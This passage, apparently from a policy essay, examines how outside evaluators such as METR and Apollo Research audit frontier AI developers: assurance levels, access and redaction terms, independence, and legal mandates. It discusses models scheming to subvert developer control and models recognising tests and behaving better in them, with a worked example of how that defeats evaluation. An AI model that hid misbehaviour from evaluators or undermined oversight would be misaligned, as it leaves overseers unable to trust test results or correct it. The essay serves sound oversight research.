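| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
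| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That nobody has an entirely new way to evade checks or break well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor tests a particular system and reads a limited amount of internal material. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's tests, examining training logs and checking that the audited model is the one the company has released. An AAL-3 auditor may examine any part of the company and should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to hold up even against a well-resourced company that exploits every chance to cheat. Brundage and colleagues guess that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

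The paper uses "healthy skepticism" to mean a fresh outside view that guards against groupthink. The levels themselves reflect the accountants' norm more closely, because they require an auditor to state which of the company's claims the conclusion depends on. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most representations at face value, which falls short of what AS 1000 requires. The paper acknowledges that some other fields would not call this an audit. AAL-2 comes closer on evidence, but the auditor still assumes that the company is not being deceptive, which amounts to assuming honesty. AAL-4 sets out procedures based on presumptive doubt.

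Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice because, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. The few with more access usually tested a model only once. They gave little attention to how the company made decisions, and they often worked under confidential contracts on terms that the developer could influence. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators working this way can assess a model correctly but still misjudge the company. For example, testing a well-behaved public model reveals little about a riskier one that staff use internally.

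The higher levels were out of reach for technical and organisational reasons. At AAL-3 an auditor needs full access to every model and a reliable account of how the company used its computing power, so that a large secret training run would show up as missing computation. The paper describes such accounting as technically difficult. AAL-4 adds checks built into the hardware, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections by several independent teams. Some tools for protecting secrets existed, but researchers had tried one promising system only on small models that were not in commercial use. AAL-3 also calls for accredited auditors paid by someone other than the company, and an oversight body that reads their unredacted reports. The paper recommends creating a body for AI auditors modelled on the PCAOB.

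The proposal is stricter than accounting on one point, because it says auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. It cites international and American audit standards as precedent, but a financial auditor's disclaimer of opinion does not imply that the hidden facts are bad. An adverse inference would give a developer more reason to cooperate, but it would sometimes penalise one that had a legitimate secret to protect.

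### Claims that an evaluator can try to falsify

In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which Anderljung also co-wrote, recommended that these assessments be continuous and produce detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, proposed in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Apollo presents many of the principles as adaptations of independent auditing in other high-stakes industries.

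The next day, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that, in Apollo's view, a developer must be able to make to continue safely. All four concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control that model or its successors.

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
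2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the developer was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect reasoning about subversion if it occurred.

This resembles the way financial auditors test management's assertions. Because Apollo has fixed the claims in advance, a developer can't leave out an awkward one, as it could if it wrote its own argument for review.

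Some of the claims are harder to test than others. A single confirmed attempt at subversion would disprove the claim that none occurred, but finding no attempts supports the claim only if the developer would have noticed one. That depends on whether the model's reasoning reveals what it is doing, which depends on how the developer trained it. Anthropic's first answer to METR about this training was wrong. METR had to ask Anthropic to investigate, whereas an evaluator with access to the training records could check directly for training pressure on the model's reasoning.

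Trying to falsify a claim goes a little further than AS 1000 requires, but it covers only part of the searching attitude. A model could pass all four tests and still be dangerous in a way unrelated to subversion, such as by helping a person build a weapon. Evaluators would need to test other claims, or search more freely, to find that danger.

The first trial of the design is small. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, with one line of investigation for each of the four claims. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to learn what the evaluators had to take on trust.

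## When the developer controls access

A skeptical evaluator can ask for better evidence, but the developer can refuse to provide it. Most of the evaluations that AI companies agreed to in 2026 were voluntary, so the companies had a say in whether they took part, what the evaluator could see and publish, and whether it could return. METR worked with several of these companies and has been unusually frank about the terms of that work.

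### Joining and leaving

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that METR ran early in 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public details METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on the industry that did not need the companies' approval.

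Until a company approved those details, it could leave the exercise without public notice, even after reading METR's private report and disliking it. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. If companies with worse findings are more likely to leave, a report on the ones that stay will make the industry look safer than it is. By contrast, a public company in the United States that dismisses its auditor has to disclose the dismissal in an SEC filing.

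METR says it offered the silent exit partly because its work depends on good relationships with companies. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a first attempt, since some companies might not have joined otherwise. But evaluators can't make up for a company's departure by being more skeptical of the companies that remain.

### What the evaluator sees

Even a company that stays may supply most of the evidence itself. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Auditors would call much of this information management representation. METR also ran a small number of its own tests, with ten business days of access to the model.

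A company can also withdraw evidence partway through an evaluation. In the autumn METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached any conclusion. The reason may have been innocent, but an auditor would call this a scope limitation. METR could report that the check had not happened, but it couldn't replace the missing figures.

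Test results can mislead even when the developer hands over everything in good faith. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and they may behave better in a test than in real use.

Running more tests is a poor remedy. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will misbehave in only 0.2% of tests, so an evaluator who runs 500 of them has about a 37% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the model couldn't recognise tests, that chance would be about 1 in 24,000.

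When a model passes a test, the evaluator needs to know whether it is well behaved or merely noticed that it was being tested. Its answers may look the same either way, so Apollo Research asks for access to the calculations inside the network as well as the model's output. Researchers can look in those calculations for signs that the model is treating a task as a test, then try suppressing those signs to see whether its behaviour changes. The method is imperfect because suppressing one signal may disturb others, but evaluators can't try it if they can only send the model questions.

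Evaluators can also examine what the model did when nobody was running a safety test. OpenAI's November agreement with METR covers records from OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within that run. The model might still treat tasks in that run as tests, and the agreement doesn't let METR look for problems in other runs.

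A developer's staff can contradict its official account, which is why METR wanted to interview Anthropic employees in its 2025 review. But employees need to feel safe doing so. TechCrunch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing information with METR, though the account is disputed. Companies can have good reasons to punish leaks, but employees who hear of such a case may become more guarded with evaluators, even in conversations the company has authorised.

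Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also bars it from publishing information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. One advantage is that an attestation makes the company answerable for what was previously one person's remark. But the condition also lets management decide whether to confirm evidence against itself. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers at least know that something is missing.

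### What readers see

In November METR published its most detailed look inside a developer so far, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked on it for eleven weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

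METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. The report also includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

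The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which METR estimates has been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. A reader might sensibly settle on a lower figure than METR did, but can't tell how far the hidden evidence should change their mind. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might disagree with METR.

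According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. This is a serious reason and not only a commercial one, because if rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing the details of how one company achieved it could increase the danger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also cites the risk of helping malicious actors and the commercial sensitivity of information about computing power and training. But a company would want to hide much of this anyway, so outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were necessary.

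Financial auditors also keep most of their evidence private, so investors have to trust their judgment. But a PCAOB inspector can read the auditor's working papers and decide whether the evidence supported the audit opinion, and METR has no equivalent inspector. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report, which would be a one-off version of the same check.

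Anthropic's terms had been stricter weeks earlier. It could edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, although METR signed off on the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the three METR staff changed none of their conclusions. They had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced new terms on 15 October.

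Under the new terms, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic can still require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it can't veto publication. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

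| | Anthropic's terms for METR, October 2026 | OpenAI's agreements, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | Whatever OpenAI and the assessor agree that a particular assessment needs |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, though OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can have confidential information removed, but under Apollo's terms not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

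An evaluator with an employee's access can follow a lead into an unplanned area, while one with an agreed scope may have to ask permission first. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that its agreements with them fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting a different commitment, the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

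Anthropic's terms look better on paper, but its November redactions show how much can depend on what counts as "narrow". METR began the redacted assessment in August, before the announcement, and Anthropic could redact anything non-public. If future redactions are equally broad, METR will learn much more from employee-like access, but little of it will reach readers.

### Whether the evaluator can afford to be critical

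An evaluator that wants a developer to give it access again has a reason to be polite to that developer. METR acknowledges that in its pilot this incentive affected "lower-level judgment calls", including which redactions it contested. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

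Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is normally good practice, but if flattering claims of the same quality stay in, the report will favour the companies even though every sentence is true. The revised fraud standard for financial auditors guards against a similar bias by directing them not to favour evidence that supports management.

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the problem goes much deeper. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators employee-like access and gave METR as an example. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the question in the title with a flat no, for four reasons:

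- METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside.
- METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. Gyges also traces some of its funding, through a RAND programme, to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.
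- METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands.
- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

The argument about size is the easiest to answer, because auditors also test samples and don't need to match a company's headcount. METR's November assessment took only about half a person-year, but it addressed one question rather than everything Anthropic does. METR said in an August note in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably manage without free tokens. This funding doesn't address Gyges's point about where donors got their wealth. Gyges also suspects the RAND money was always meant for METR, but concedes this is a guess.

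The social ties are harder to dismiss. METR discloses them, and in November it disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. These are sensible precautions, but a reviewer from the same social circle may share the unconscious bias.

METR's best defence is that it has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and found that the argument didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and vague questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

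METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Access to the private version of the risk report helped METR assess this. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

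This record is hard to reconcile with Gyges's picture of METR staff "hanging out with their friends". An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to find a miscounted survey answer, let alone publish it. But METR agreed both times that the risk was low, so neither review shows what would happen if it told Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to keep using. The two sides nearly agree on the last of Gyges's four points, because METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

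### What there is to audit against

A financial auditor compares accounts with detailed rules, such as those for when a company may record a sale, but AI evaluators have no comparably settled rules. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this makes talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

On this view, companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. Cotra would rather have outside investigators act like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk, finding creative ways to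 test them and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but they could judge the reasoning for themselves and spot an evaluator who was too friendly to the company.

Cotra is right about the broadest claims. Nobody can audit "the risk is very low" the way an accountant audits a bank balance. But many of the narrower claims behind it can be checked. METR didn't need a settled science of catastrophic risk to find out how Anthropic had counted a survey answer, and Apollo's four claims about subversion are meant to give evaluators something more definite to test. Skepticism works well on claims like these, but even the most skeptical evaluator may still not know how much evidence would be enough for the broad ones.

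METR's November assessment also shows how difficult Cotra's alternative is. METR investigated an open question, much as Cotra recommends, but had to withhold most of its best evidence. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some material to protect intellectual property. When the redactions are this extensive, though, readers must again trust the evaluator's judgment, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

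### Better contracts, disclaimers and legal duties

The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum sets minimum conditions that would close several of these gaps. Under its terms, evaluators would have the access of a highly privileged employee, and could speak to staff one to one and take concerns directly to the company's board. Redactions would be limited to critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and the redaction process would have a time limit. The conditions also include funding that evaluators can count on after an unflattering report. This would address part of METR's worry about losing access, but it wouldn't restore access that a developer had withdrawn.

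These conditions would rule out a blanket right to redact non-public information. But they might not have changed much in November, because Anthropic could have described many of its redactions as protecting intellectual property. A company would also have to agree to them. The Forum counts METR's pilot among the early adopters of AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations, but companies in that pilot could still leave without anyone finding out.

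Disclosing what a company withheld is easier and already happens. It works best when the evaluator has to do it every time. In the pilot, METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note. A public list of every company that started an evaluation, and every planned check that a company cancelled, would give the evaluator less discretion and make it harder for a company to withdraw unnoticed.

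Evaluators could also adopt something like the auditor's disclaimer of opinion. It would suit the cancelled check on computing power, where METR never got the evidence, but not the rest of the November assessment, where METR had seen the redacted evidence and had grounds for its conclusions. There, a second reader with full access would help more, such as the oversight body that Brundage and colleagues want for their higher assurance levels. A disclaimer would also be more effective if it had consequences for the developer. A public company needs an audit opinion, so its managers have a strong reason to give the auditor the missing evidence, whereas an AI developer that gets a disclaimer in a voluntary evaluation can carry on as before.

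Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The daily work may well be similar, since both groups work among the staff and see internal records, and neither is paid by the company it examines. But American bank examiners get their powers from law. A bank can't choose its examiners, narrow their questions or make them leave, and their regulator can order it to change. Gyges thinks this difference is so large that it makes the comparison dishonest. That accusation goes too far, since Amodei offered banking as a precedent for on-site supervisors and did not claim that METR would have a regulator's powers.

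The comparison with bank examiners is also weak because METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence depends largely on what it can tell the public. Bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, and that system can work because the regulator acts on them privately. Redactions therefore limit METR's influence much more than confidentiality limits a bank examiner's.

Legislators have started to require some outside review. Illinois's SB 315, described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. A developer under this duty can't go without an auditor, which weakens its threat to end an awkward relationship. But mandatory audits achieve little unless the auditor can insist on seeing evidence and doesn't depend on the developer for the next contract.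 Factories in Gujarat were also legally required to submit audits, and the auditors they chose and paid routinely reported false readings.
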